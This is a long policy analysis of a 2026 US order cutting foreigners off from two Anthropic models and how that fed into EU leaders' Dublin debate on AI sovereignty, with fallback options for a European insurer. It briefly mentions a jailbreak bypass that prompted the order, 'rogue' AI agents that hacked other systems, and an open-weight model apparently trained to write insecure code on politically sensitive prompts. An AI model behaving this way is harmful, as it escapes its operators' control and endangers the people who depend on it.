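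Edward Fishman, who studies economic coercion at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sympathised with the safety reasons for restricting Anthropic's models. But he thought diplomats would struggle to persuade Europeans, because the administration had used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies. Europeans feared that if their businesses relied heavily on American models, Washington could later use that reliance against them.

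The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026) reports that Austria had suggested hosting Anthropic in Europe. Moving only the company's servers would probably not have freed it from American jurisdiction in June, because the order also covered transfers of the models within a foreign country.

By 21 July, when Politico reported Costa's plan for a leaders' debate on AI, the EU had asked Washington for guaranteed access and failed to get it. Semafor mentioned the planned debate and Rubio's instruction in the same item, but did not claim that either had led to the other. Viola's failure to secure access is a more plausible influence on Costa than Rubio's instruction, because it gave European leaders a practical reason to look for other ways to protect their access. It is not known whether Costa had it in mind.

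### Closer ties with Canada

In October the EU and Canada, another dissatisfied customer of American AI, were preparing to announce a broad partnership pact. Reiners saw the pact as an attempt to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI, but he gave no details of what it would do about AI.

Canada had its own reasons to want one, since it was outside Pax Silica and its citizens had lost the same two models in June. Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former central banker, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of a "model risk" that no government could contain alone. In finance, the term usually means the danger of relying on a faulty model, but Carney was worried about whole economies relying on the same few AI systems.

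A joint approach could give the EU and Canada more bargaining power as buyers and let them share the cost of computing centres or open-weight models. It would not replace Nvidia's processors, which neither of them makes. Closer cooperation with Canada is not clear evidence of the cutoff's influence, because the two had already signed a security and defence partnership in June 2025, after Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of making it the 51st American state. A commitment in the new pact to keep AI services running if a foreign supplier withdrew would be much clearer evidence.

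## How Costa made the case for AI sovereignty in Dublin

António Costa chose the theme of the Dublin meeting, so his letters and speeches are the most direct evidence of why the leaders spent the day on AI. His invitation to the June European Council is a useful baseline because he sent it on 11 June, the day before the US order. That Council met a week later, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable.

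### From the June letter to the Dublin letter

In the June letter Costa put the economy first. He asked the leaders to review progress on an agenda called "One Europe, One Market" and, over dinner, to discuss global macroeconomic imbalances, broadly the large trade surpluses and deficits of the major economies. He wrote that Europe had to do its "economic homework", but that fair competition also required a level playing field. On security, he wrote about the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and about Russian drones, one of which had crashed into a residential building in Romania with explosives on board. He did not mention AI, technological dependence, sovereignty or the United States, although the Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package only eight days earlier.

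Costa had already discussed AI and foreign dependence together in February, four months before the cutoff. In *Remarks by President Antonio Costa at the press conference*, given after that month's leaders' retreat, Costa (2026) listed AI as one of six sectors he had heard mentioned in the room, along with defence, space, clean technology, quantum technology and payment systems. "We will map and identify our dependencies", he said, and he promised to tackle them by diversifying. He also reported broad agreement that Europe should favour its own suppliers in a few strategic sectors.

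The Dublin meeting was also scheduled before the cutoff. A copy of the notice from the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, saved on 11 June, already lists the date as 13 November and the subject as "topical issues and strategic priorities". Costa therefore had an autumn meeting with no specific theme before the US government wrote to Anthropic.

By 21 July, when Politico reported his plan for a leaders' debate on AI, Costa had a theme but had not settled on the meeting. According to RANE, preparations had begun but the agenda was still open. Politico's report came 40 days after the June letter. In that time the US government cut off the two models, G7 governments discussed trusted-partner access with Lutnick, and Roberto Viola failed to get a guarantee in Washington. Of all the dates, these best support the view that the cutoff affected the agenda. But Costa may have formed the plan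 before Politico reported it. The June letter dealt only with the June agenda, so he could already have been preparing an autumn debate without mentioning it there.

Five months passed between the order and the debate in Dublin, and Costa did not use the first meeting available. On 8 October Costa (2026), in *European Council of 15-16 October 2026*, invited the leaders to Brussels, and the official summary of his letter lists competitiveness, Ukraine, the next long-term budget, the Middle East, defence and security, migration, and enlargement and reforms. AI is not on the list, although leaders could have raised it under competitiveness. October would have been the natural time to discuss the cutoff if he had thought of it as an emergency. He may have preferred Dublin because an informal meeting could give most of a day to one subject and did not have to end with an agreed text.

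Κωστάκη (2026), in *Κόστα*, reported for the Cyprus News Agency that Costa had called for a global system of AI governance under the United Nations at the UN General Assembly that September. He had taken much the same position at the Security Council a year earlier, well before Anthropic released either model.

The invitation to Dublin followed on 3 November. Its official page (Costa, 2026, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*) lists it under artificial intelligence and digital infrastructure. In the sentence that newspapers quoted, Costa gave "the rapid pace of AI development" as his reason for a first dedicated discussion. He wanted the leaders to discuss AI's opportunities and, in the version printed by The Brussels Times, its "transformative impact on our economies and societies". Stanciuc quotes a slightly different wording, probably because one version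 is a translation.

The phrase "AI sovereignty" comes from a post Costa published on X the same evening. In it he named three aims: strengthening the EU's competitiveness, strengthening its AI sovereignty, and contributing to international cooperation on AI governance. His letter probably covered more than its one famous sentence. Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ budú v Dubline rokovať o umelej inteligencii a jej vplyve* (2026), a Slovak agency report from that evening, reports that Costa also listed technological sovereignty and security among the topics.

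Neither the post nor the passages newspapers quoted from the letter mention the cutoff, Anthropic or the United States. Reporters would have had strong reason to quote a sentence about the June order, since it would have been the most newsworthy in the letter.

### How the press joined the cutoff to the agenda

The best-known link between the cutoff and the Dublin summit comes from Hürriyet Daily News, which on 4 November mentioned "jitters" over the cutoff directly before Costa's post about AI sovereignty. The paper did not say who had the jitters and quoted no official who connected them with the summit, though readers will naturally assume that they explain the post. It also wrote, slightly inaccurately, that the US had cut off "all foreign nations", when the order applied to foreign nationals.

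The Brussels Times, with the Belgian news agency Belga, reported on the same announcement on the same day but gave different background. Its article covers the debate over how to regulate AI without harming competitiveness, the safety incidents that had strengthened calls for oversight, and a voluntary code of conduct that large American technology companies had signed in September. It does not mention the cutoff. Since the two newsrooms explained the same post from Costa with different events, the link to the cutoff in Hürriyet is better evidence of what journalists found relevant than of what Costa had in mind.

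In July, Semafor had similarly paired Costa's plan with European worries about Washington. It also cited Politico's interpretation that AI had become a question of national security, which is closer to an explanation. But "national security" could refer to cyberattacks or military AI as easily as to a supplier switching off a model.

Thomas Regnier and Henna Virkkunen of the Commission both connected the cutoff with sovereignty within three days of the order, and in November Costa connected sovereignty with Dublin. The cutoff may have led to Dublin, but these statements would show that only if Costa had made both connections himself. Regnier and Virkkunen worked for a different institution and spoke more than a month before anyone had reported a plan for a leaders' debate.

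### The steering note

Before the meeting, the leaders received a steering note, a short paper setting out the issues. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reports that the note named computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models as areas where Europe relies on suppliers based elsewhere. EconoTimes, a small financial news site, paraphrased the note without quoting it, so the original wording may differ.

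The five items cover every layer from the chip to the finished AI service, and the June cutoff affected only the last. The Commission had already proposed laws on chips and cloud services on 3 June, and the European Parliament had complained in January about dependence on foreign software and infrastructure. An official could have written nearly the same list in May. The cutoff made advanced models a more urgent item, but European finance ministers were already asking for access to one in the spring.

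According to EconoTimes, the note tied stronger European capacity to public and private investment, new infrastructure, and affordable clean energy. Energy matters because data centres use so much electricity that its price affects where companies build them. These measures all address the broad problem that Europeans build too little of the technology they use. Cheaper power for data centres that open in 2030 would not help a hospital that lost an online model tomorrow. The hospital would need a second model, already tested, on servers that no foreign government could order anyone to switch off.

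The note also described the suppliers as based outside Europe, which includes Taiwanese chipmakers and Chinese developers as well as American companies. This wording may have been diplomatic politeness, but it is also accurate, since Europe depends on factories in Asia for many of its chips. However, it doesn't distinguish American suppliers from the others, a difference that mattered in June, when the US government acted through its power over an American company.

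### Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton

Costa invited two outsiders, Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, to speak to the leaders. Mensch runs Mistral, the French company that most people regard as Europe's leading AI developer, though Hürriyet Daily News notes that its technology lags behind its American and Chinese competitors'. Hinton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and has since become known for warning that people may lose control of advanced AI. Stanciuc calls Mensch the "standard-bearer" for European AI sovereignty and Hinton "the field's most prominent worrier".

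The choice of guests suits the aims in Costa's post, since Mensch could speak about competitiveness and sovereignty, and Hinton about why governments need to cooperate on governing AI. Neither came from an American AI company, whereas the G7 leaders had lunch in June with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mensch was the obvious guest for Dublin because the Europeans, who had been trying to get access to American models at Evian, were now discussing what to build themselves.

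He also had a commercial interest. Mistral would be among the first to benefit if European governments and companies relied less on American models, and the cutoff helped its sales staff make that case. This does not make him wrong about the risk, but the leaders heard about sovereignty from someone who sells one way of achieving it. Nobody on the guest list spoke for buyers such as Siemens or Renault, which had told Reuters in June that they preferred to mix suppliers from several countries.

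The cutoff is a weaker explanation for Hinton's presence. He was there as an expert on whether people can control AI. If the meeting had been called mainly because Washington had switched off two models, an expert on export controls or on keeping services running would have been more useful.

### The discussion on 13 November

The leaders discussed how businesses and public administrations could use AI more widely, and how Europe could reduce its critical dependencies. According to EconoTimes, they then discussed, with Mensch and Hinton present, AI's effects on fundamental rights and children's rights, democratic processes, labour markets, market concentration and cybersecurity, as well as its wider safety. Dependence was therefore one of many subjects. It is related to market concentration, since a market with three suppliers leaves customers few alternatives, but concentration would be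 a problem even if all three were European.

Afterwards, Costa spoke mostly about money. He said catching up with competitors would take substantial new funding, and he pointed to the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, part of the EU's next long-term budget, as decisive. The account of the meeting that EconoTimes used did not specify how governments and private investors would share the cost.

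Costa's other theme was trust, without which, he said, "AI strategy cannot succeed." He presumably meant public trust in the technology, since Xinhua reports that he also stressed supervision and international cooperation, and wanted to make AI's effects on society a central theme of the EU's 2027 Social Summit. In June, Virkkunen had written about trust between allies, saying that Europe would remain a trusted partner of the United States. By November, Costa seems to have been more concerned about public acceptance of AI in Europe than about losing access to American models.

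Emmanuel Macron came closest to a specific industrial demand. In a post on X, he called for more investment and faster decisions, and said European AI companies should be able to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. He announced that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December to strengthen Europe's technological independence. A company like Mistral needs computing power, capital and customers to grow. A European bank worried about losing its American model has different needs, and Macron's proposals would help it only later, if the companies he wants to support produce something good enough to switch to.

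Costa returned to the subject in a speech in Brussels that the European Council publicised on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026) reports that he recalled the discussion in Dublin and said the EU should aim to be a leading player across the whole "AI value chain", from research to deployment. He argued that this would require investment, affordable clean energy and secure supply chains, and he gave at least as much attention to democracy, privacy, employment and human dignity. The call for secure supply chains is closest to the lesson of the June cutoff, but the phrase refers to minerals and chips more often than to online services, and the article again does not mention the cutoff.

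Over time, these texts focus more on AI and use the word sovereignty more, but they don't move towards its narrow sense. In February Costa promised to map dependencies and diversify, roughly as a company does when it keeps a second supplier ready. In November and December he talked more about investment and leading the field. If the cutoff had been his main concern, he would probably have moved in the opposite direction.

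### Ukraine takes part of the day

As of 3 November, AI was the only subject of the meeting. By the day of the meeting, the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) page described the leaders as meeting "to discuss AI and support for Ukraine".

The change came from events in Dublin that week. On Thursday 12 November, about 50 European leaders, including President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine, were in the city for the European Political Community, a twice-yearly gathering of EU and non-EU countries. Two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, flew in to meet Zelenskyy after talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow. The EU leaders then had to decide quickly who would represent Europe if peace negotiations followed.

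EU leaders disagreed about who should speak for Europe. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026), published at 7 a.m. Brussels time on the day of the meeting, predicted that this question would dominate the day. The leaders did hold their AI discussion, but when Costa spoke to the press that afternoon, he also announced a negotiating team of the EU institutions and five countries (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland) and said that Europe must speak with "one clear and united voice". A headline note in EconoTimes points out that the European Council's own account called this line-up a proposal. Even so, it was more definite than anything the leaders settled on AI, which they agreed to discuss again at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, on 5 February 2027.

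Informal meetings do not produce decisions, and this one also lost part of its time, so the thin result on AI does not prove that the leaders cared little about the cutoff or about sovereignty.

Costa may also have kept silent about the United States because of Ukraine. European leaders wanted a place in the negotiations that American envoys were running, and they wanted American support for Ukraine to continue. Criticising Washington for an order it had lifted four months earlier was unlikely to help with either. Von der Leyen had been similarly discreet in her opening statement at Evian, although her spokesperson had criticised the order the day before. Costa's public silence about the cutoff is therefore only weak evidence against its influence, since he might have given much the same speech that week however much he was thinking about it.

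### Other reasons for the agenda

#### The budget

The EU's next long-term budget explains the timing of the Dublin debate at least as well as the cutoff does. In his letter of 11 June, a day before the US order, Costa had asked the leaders to concentrate on what would allow an agreement on the budget "by the end of the year". Anyone who wanted money for AI between 2028 and 2034 therefore had to make the case in the autumn of 2026.

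European business leaders and scientists were working to the same deadline. The54, a group built around 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, addressed its open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) to the 27 leaders, Costa and von der Leyen. The group published it on 15 October, the day the regular summit opened in Brussels, and warned that whatever the budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". It also wrote that Europe was falling further behind every quarter in talent, companies and technological sovereignty. Its five priorities are simpler rules, help for growing companies, investment, flagship research institutions and a strategy to compete, and none covers what to do if a foreign supplier withdraws.

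The fight over competitiveness spending had also delayed the EU's own AI gigafactories. This gave Costa a practical reason to bring the leaders together, since only they could settle the size of the budget. But the budget does not explain why AI was the day's only topic, because defence, energy and chips were competing for the same money.

#### Safety incidents and cyberattacks

A run of incidents with AI agents helps to explain that choice. On 14 October Ireland hosted an International AI Summit in Dublin, separate from the leaders' meeting a month later. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reported that Virkkunen told the summit that hacking and "so-called rogue AI" undermined trust in the technology. A co-founder of Google DeepMind called the recent incidents "early warning shots". In June Virkkunen had responded to the cutoff by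 arguing for sovereignty, but the incidents she warned about in October, at the opening of the EU's month of AI events, had nothing to do with export controls.

The rest of that summit was more cheerful. Carolan (2026) reports in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* that the Irish government billed it as a way of using AI to "revolutionize Europe's competitiveness". Virkkunen described Europe as a future "AI continent" and closed with a reference to a Seamus Heaney poem about digging, to make the point that every generation needs its tools. The government also used the October event to launch a "Dublin Declaration" on "trusted, safe and sovereign AI", which the EU's leaders did not adopt in November. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment had been announcing the summit, with Virkkunen as a keynote speaker, since March, so sovereignty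 fitted into a programme the government had planned before the cutoff.

Safety incidents explain well the parts of the Dublin agenda unrelated to the cutoff, such as governance, Hinton's invitation and Costa's remark about trust. They do not explain the talk of dependence well, because an agent that escapes its operators is just as dangerous if a European company built it.

The risk of cyberattacks makes access to foreign models a security question as well as a commercial one, consistent with Politico's account of Costa's thinking in July. A bank that cannot use the best models may be slower to find vulnerabilities in its own systems, which is why European finance ministers asked for Mythos in the spring. The argument predates the cutoff, but the cutoff would have strengthened it considerably by taking away the models that European defenders were waiting for.

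#### The pace of AI

Costa's own explanation was that AI was developing quickly. He almost certainly meant it, but it does little to help choose between the other explanations, because AI was also developing quickly in June, when he left it out of his letter, and the year before. Something else must have turned a general awareness of AI into a scheduled discussion. The budget deadline, the incidents and the cutoff could each have done that.

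Costa's habit of giving each informal meeting a single theme may also have helped put AI on the agenda, since the Dublin meeting still needed one. AI was a strong candidate by the summer, and the cutoff probably made it stronger.

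## Whether Washington could cut access again

The case for spending on AI sovereignty is stronger if a cutoff like June's is likely to happen again. In October, Nick Reiners called European fears of a kill switch "overblown" in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. He considers the June order a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak, in which officials used export controls because they had no other tool. The order also hurt an American company, and he argues that the White House has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than making its most profitable firms shut off their services.

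He also points out that in 2025 the administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia's chip sales to China, reasoning that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Huawei. Officials presumably understand that allies who lose access to American models could also turn to other suppliers.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, had reached a similar view in June. In *The Anthropic episode*, he notes that the government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. No law gave officials a clear and immediate way to force that. Export controls apply to foreigners, so the order did too. In the 1990s the US similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans used it freely at home.

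People who take the threat more seriously can accept most of this. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) also describes the order as a general withdrawal from foreign markets, not an attack on one country. But it argues that the US government holds the power to cut off a service, and that a supplier's contracts and goodwill give way when the government uses that power. Only Washington can limit it. The French MP Philippe Latombe went further, saying the cutoff had proved wrong everyone who claimed the US would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe.

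A hospital that loses a model suffers the same damage whatever the motive, but the motive matters for predicting the next cutoff. Reiners's argument has a gap here, because the consequences of a cutoff should deter a government calmly planning to pressure its allies but do much less to deter officials acting in a hurry. If Reiners is right about June, Washington could well issue another hasty order, even though a deliberate campaign against Europe is unlikely.

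### The legal power

The government never had to defend the June order in court. Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit after international access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible. He thought it was clearest for a model's weights, but controlling those would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not its ordinary customers. Commerce's power over remote use is doubtful, but the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, would give the department better grounds for a second order if it became law.

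Harvard Law Review mentions an exception for software already in wide circulation, which Anthropic might also be able to use as a defence. The exception would fit a public model like Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

American judges sometimes overrule the administration on national security. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of Anthropic. She wrote that an empty appeal to national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But that ruling took months, which would be too slow to prevent another sudden cutoff.

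### Reasons to use it

The government cited security as its reason for the June cutoff, and that reason will come up again as models get better at hacking. Officials can now address many concerns before a model's release, which should reduce the need for sudden orders. But HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) points out that Anthropic had previewed the model for the government before launch and worked with it on the risks. The government still issued the order, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass after the model was on sale.

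The main reason not to issue another order is that it would harm American exports. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the cutoff undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad, because it made many countries want AI sovereignty more. Each unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable, according to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks. Reiners likewise thinks Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models irresistible.

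Another deterrent may have weakened since June, when American customers also lost the models and so had a reason to want the order lifted. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. If Anthropic can sort users this way, a future order could cut off everyone except Americans, which would do the administration less political harm at home. Commerce could also use the data to exempt allies.

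### Europe as a target

A cutoff aimed at Europe would need a different motive, such as a trade dispute or another quarrel over Greenland. Tech Policy Press' *Washington could activate a kill switch to terminate European access* judges the likelihood remote. The EU and the US have the world's largest trade and investment relationship, worth €1.6 trillion in 2023. Even hinting at a cutoff could damage that relationship and weaken American technology companies in Europe.

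At Evian, President Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by the Dominican Republic Post. The description is fair, but it does not imply hostility to Europe in particular.

Smaller targets are more vulnerable. When the US sanctioned Karim Khan of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect his email. Chavez writes that the company later corrected this, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. He also writes that in February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting MBaer, a Swiss bank, off from the American financial system. The day after the proposal, the bank gave up its appeal against losing its Swiss licence and went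 into liquidation, though the Treasury never finalised the measure.

Sanctions have already cut off particular European people and institutions from services, and could easily do so again. Another order covering all foreigners is plausible, especially after a serious security scare. An order against the whole EU is the least likely of the three, and the June cutoff is poor evidence that one would follow.

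### US rules since July

Reiners wrote in October that US controls on the most advanced models had "only tightened" since the G7 discussed trusted partners in June. He cites a Reuters report of 13 June about the original order, but that order came before the G7 talks, and Lutnick lifted it on 30 June. The claim therefore appears to be wrong about formal export controls on models, though Commerce could have sent another private letter that nobody has reported. It is easier to defend as a claim about informal control.

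An early example came in June, when the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so, but argued in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration dropped the limits by 8 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that lifting them amounted to approval, since OpenAI did not need any. Ten days later, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

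In early August the White House finished the model-review framework that President Trump had ordered in June. It provides for a 30-day government review before release, during which the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some "trusted partners" would get early access, but that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

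The White House has not published the framework's text. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. European officials therefore cannot tell whether they are eligible for early access or whether an American company would be allowed to offer it.

Adam Conner had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because companies know what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but HSF Kramer's lawyers make much the same point about the threat of export controls. The executive order says that it creates no mandatory licensing.

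By September the White House had also loosened its policy by narrowing Gold Eagle, an initiative on early access to new models, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Members of Congress had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", but the bill responds to AI agents that hacked other systems and is unrelated to Europe's fears of losing access. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Such a law would make cutoffs less arbitrary, but it would also remove doubt about whether the government may order them.

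The clearest formal tightening came after Reiners wrote, on 15 November, two days after the Dublin meeting, when Commerce announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or owned by companies based there. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A European data centre with Chinese customers might need a licence, but the rule does not restrict Europeans' use of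 American AI models.

### Later models and other ways to lose access

GPT-5.6 reached Europeans about two weeks late because its limited release covered only a handful of American organisations, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Most Americans also had to wait.

OpenAI launched its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, after a voluntary review by the US government. It gave businesses and security partners access first, and *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that Business and Pro customers began receiving it a day later. The AI Downside's blog post *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) claims that the model did not reach Europe at all, citing the lack of an option to keep customers' data in the EU. That could rule the model out for a bank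 or public body with strict data rules, but it does not bar Europeans from using it.

Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of security worries, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The company made that decision itself, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview in the spring. In May, by contrast, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European defenders, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted*. On 1 July the Commission said it was using that model while it waited for Mythos.

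| How users lose access | Example from 2026 | Did they lose a model already in use? | Who could restore or grant access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Fable 5, June | Yes, within hours | The US government or a court |
| Delay at the government's request | GPT-5.6, June and July | No | OpenAI, at the risk of an order |
| Company's own decision | GPT-6.1, September | No | OpenAI |
| Price or terms | GPT-6 Astra, September | No | OpenAI |

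Of these four cases, only the government order took away a model that people were already using. During a delay, customers keep the older model, so a two-week wait might hardly affect an accounting firm, but it would matter to a bank's security team if attackers got a comparable model first. Higher prices restrict access even more gradually. Astra cost about two and a half times as much as its predecessor, which a large company can budget for but a small one may not be able to afford.

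A company can also withdraw a service already in use. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite network without an order from Washington. Chavez thinks contracts that make it easy to leave can reduce this risk, but a contract cannot override a government order.

Since July, Europeans have faced delays, company decisions and higher prices, but no publicly known order has withdrawn a model from them. A second model from another supplier would help in all these cases. Being able to run that model without American permission matters mainly if a government orders a cutoff, which is the rarest way to lose access but gives users the least time to react.

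### What an American guarantee would be worth

Reiners wants Washington to calm European fears by guaranteeing access, which Roberto Viola failed to obtain in June. In a partial precedent, the Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, a promise officials have called "ironclad". Chavez would go further and allow cutoffs of allies only for specific reasons, such as a serious security breach. Except in an emergency, the US would have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and essential public services such as health care would keep running. He suggests testing these terms in the American programme for exporting AI packages to allies, though GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) says the programme's exact form is still unknown.

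A later president could withdraw any such promise, and the laws that allow cutoffs would remain. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez therefore wants Congress to eventually write the limits into law, and thinks that until then a public promise would at least make a cutoff more embarrassing.

The US has occasionally gone beyond promising not to restrict a technology and given up the ability to do so. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that feature. An American company could give up the ability to cut off access to an AI model only by letting customers run their own copies.

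## Which European plans would reduce the risk

A firm that runs its own copy of a model doesn't depend on US assurances of access, but it needs machines, staff and a model good enough for the job. Cheaper arrangements protect it less. A hypothetical insurer in Ghent illustrates the differences. Its claims department has used the newest American model for a year to read accident reports and draft decisions. The order of 12 June reached Anthropic at 11:21 on Friday night, Belgian time, and Fable 5 stopped responding at about four on Saturday morning. If the insurer lost its model in the same way, its staff might not notice until claims stalled on Monday.

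### Five fallbacks for one insurer

The table assumes that the insurer has already tested its fallback. The middle column covers a repeat of the June order, which applied to two models from one developer. The right-hand column covers an order against every American AI and cloud company, which is much less likely.

| Fallback | Order like June's | Order against all US AI and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
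| Second US supplier | Service continues | Service stops |
| Same US model, hosted in Europe | Service stops | Service stops |
| Mistral model on European servers | Service continues | Service continues |
| Open-weight model on a US-owned cloud | Service continues | Service stops until the insurer moves the model |
| Open-weight model on the insurer's own machines | Service continues | Service continues |

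#### A second American supplier

OpenAI's models kept working throughout the June cutoff, and the insurer might barely notice the change if it uses them to read accident reports. The main drawback is upkeep, since someone has to maintain a second set of instructions and rerun the tests whenever either supplier updates its model. The fallback may also be more expensive. GPT-6 Astra cost about two and a half times as much as its predecessor. At that ratio, an insurer that normally pays €40,000 a month would pay an extra €60,000 for each month of a cutoff.

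Both suppliers would still answer to the same government, which restrained OpenAI as well in June.

#### An American model hosted in Europe

The June order would also have applied to a model hosted in a European data centre. Hosting it there would have kept the insurer's documents in Europe, which may help it comply with privacy law, but the insurer would still have lost the model when everyone else did.

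The result might be different if a European company held the weights and ran the model itself, because the developer could not then switch it off. But American developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models, because those weights are their most valuable property. The Commerce Department's legal power is also clearest over weights. A European host that kept running the model despite an order could face American penalties, and one with business in the United States would probably stop.

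#### A Mistral model

Mistral is a French company, so Commerce could not simply send it the kind of letter it sent Anthropic. If the insurer used a Mistral model on European servers, its claims service would keep running under both orders. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models, so a customer can keep a copy in case the company fails or an American competitor buys it.

The insurer would give up some capability, though how much depends on the task. A weaker model can still read an accident report and fill in a form. The gap matters more for finding software vulnerabilities and for agents that work alone for hours, whose small errors accumulate. Mistral has usually charged less than the leading American developers, so the insurer might save money on each claim and use some of it to pay people to check the results.

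Mistral runs its models on Nvidia processors, so it depends on US hardware. It also sells some of its models through American clouds, and customers who buy them there lose much of the protection against a US cutoff.

#### An open-weight model on an American cloud

Here the insurer rents processors from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft and runs a model whose weights it has downloaded. An order like June's would not affect the insurer, because its requests do not go to the model's developer. It pays only for the hours it uses and buys no hardware.

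The cloud company could still withdraw the machines if Washington ordered it to. But a model is much easier to move than the rest of a company's cloud services, because it is a set of files that does not change from day to day, whereas a claims database changes every minute and connects to dozens of other programs. An insurer that kept a second copy of the weights and had a standby contract with a European provider could probably have the model running again within days, though the model would be of little use if the claims database were still on the American cloud.

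#### An open-weight model on the insurer's own machines

Running an open-weight model on its own servers would give the insurer the most protection but take the most work. A large open-weight model may have a trillion parameters, the numbers that training produces. These are commonly compressed to half a byte each, so the model would take up about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has about 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for the model and the documents it is processing. Such a server costs several hundred thousand euros, and the insurer would want two in case one broke down, as well as engineers to run them.

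A large insurer could afford this, and if it kept the machines busy, they might cost less than paying an American supplier for each request. A small firm would leave them idle for most of the day. It could instead use a smaller model that fits on one or two processors, share a server with other firms, or accept a few days without AI.

The insurer would still depend on American chip designers whenever it had to replace or add processors, because Nvidia and AMD, its main alternative for this kind of chip, are both American. All five fallbacks have this dependence, though losing access to new chips would take years rather than hours to hurt the insurer.

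### The best open-weight models are Chinese

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led the open-weight models on 3 December on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If the insurer fell back on an open-weight model, it would work about as well as the model the insurer was using earlier in the year. Reiners describes Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable to their American counterparts and much cheaper to run.

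A European firm that wants the strongest model that nobody can switch off will therefore probably choose a Chinese one. The usual fear is that it would send data to China. That risk applies to the developers' online services, but a model running on the firm's own servers can send data out only if the software around it allows it.

A more serious worry is that the developer has trained the model to behave badly in ways that ordinary testing misses. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. This may be a side effect of political training rather than sabotage, but a customer would not have thought to test for it. The risk is small for an insurer whose staff check each decision, and much larger for a power company that lets a model write its control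 software.

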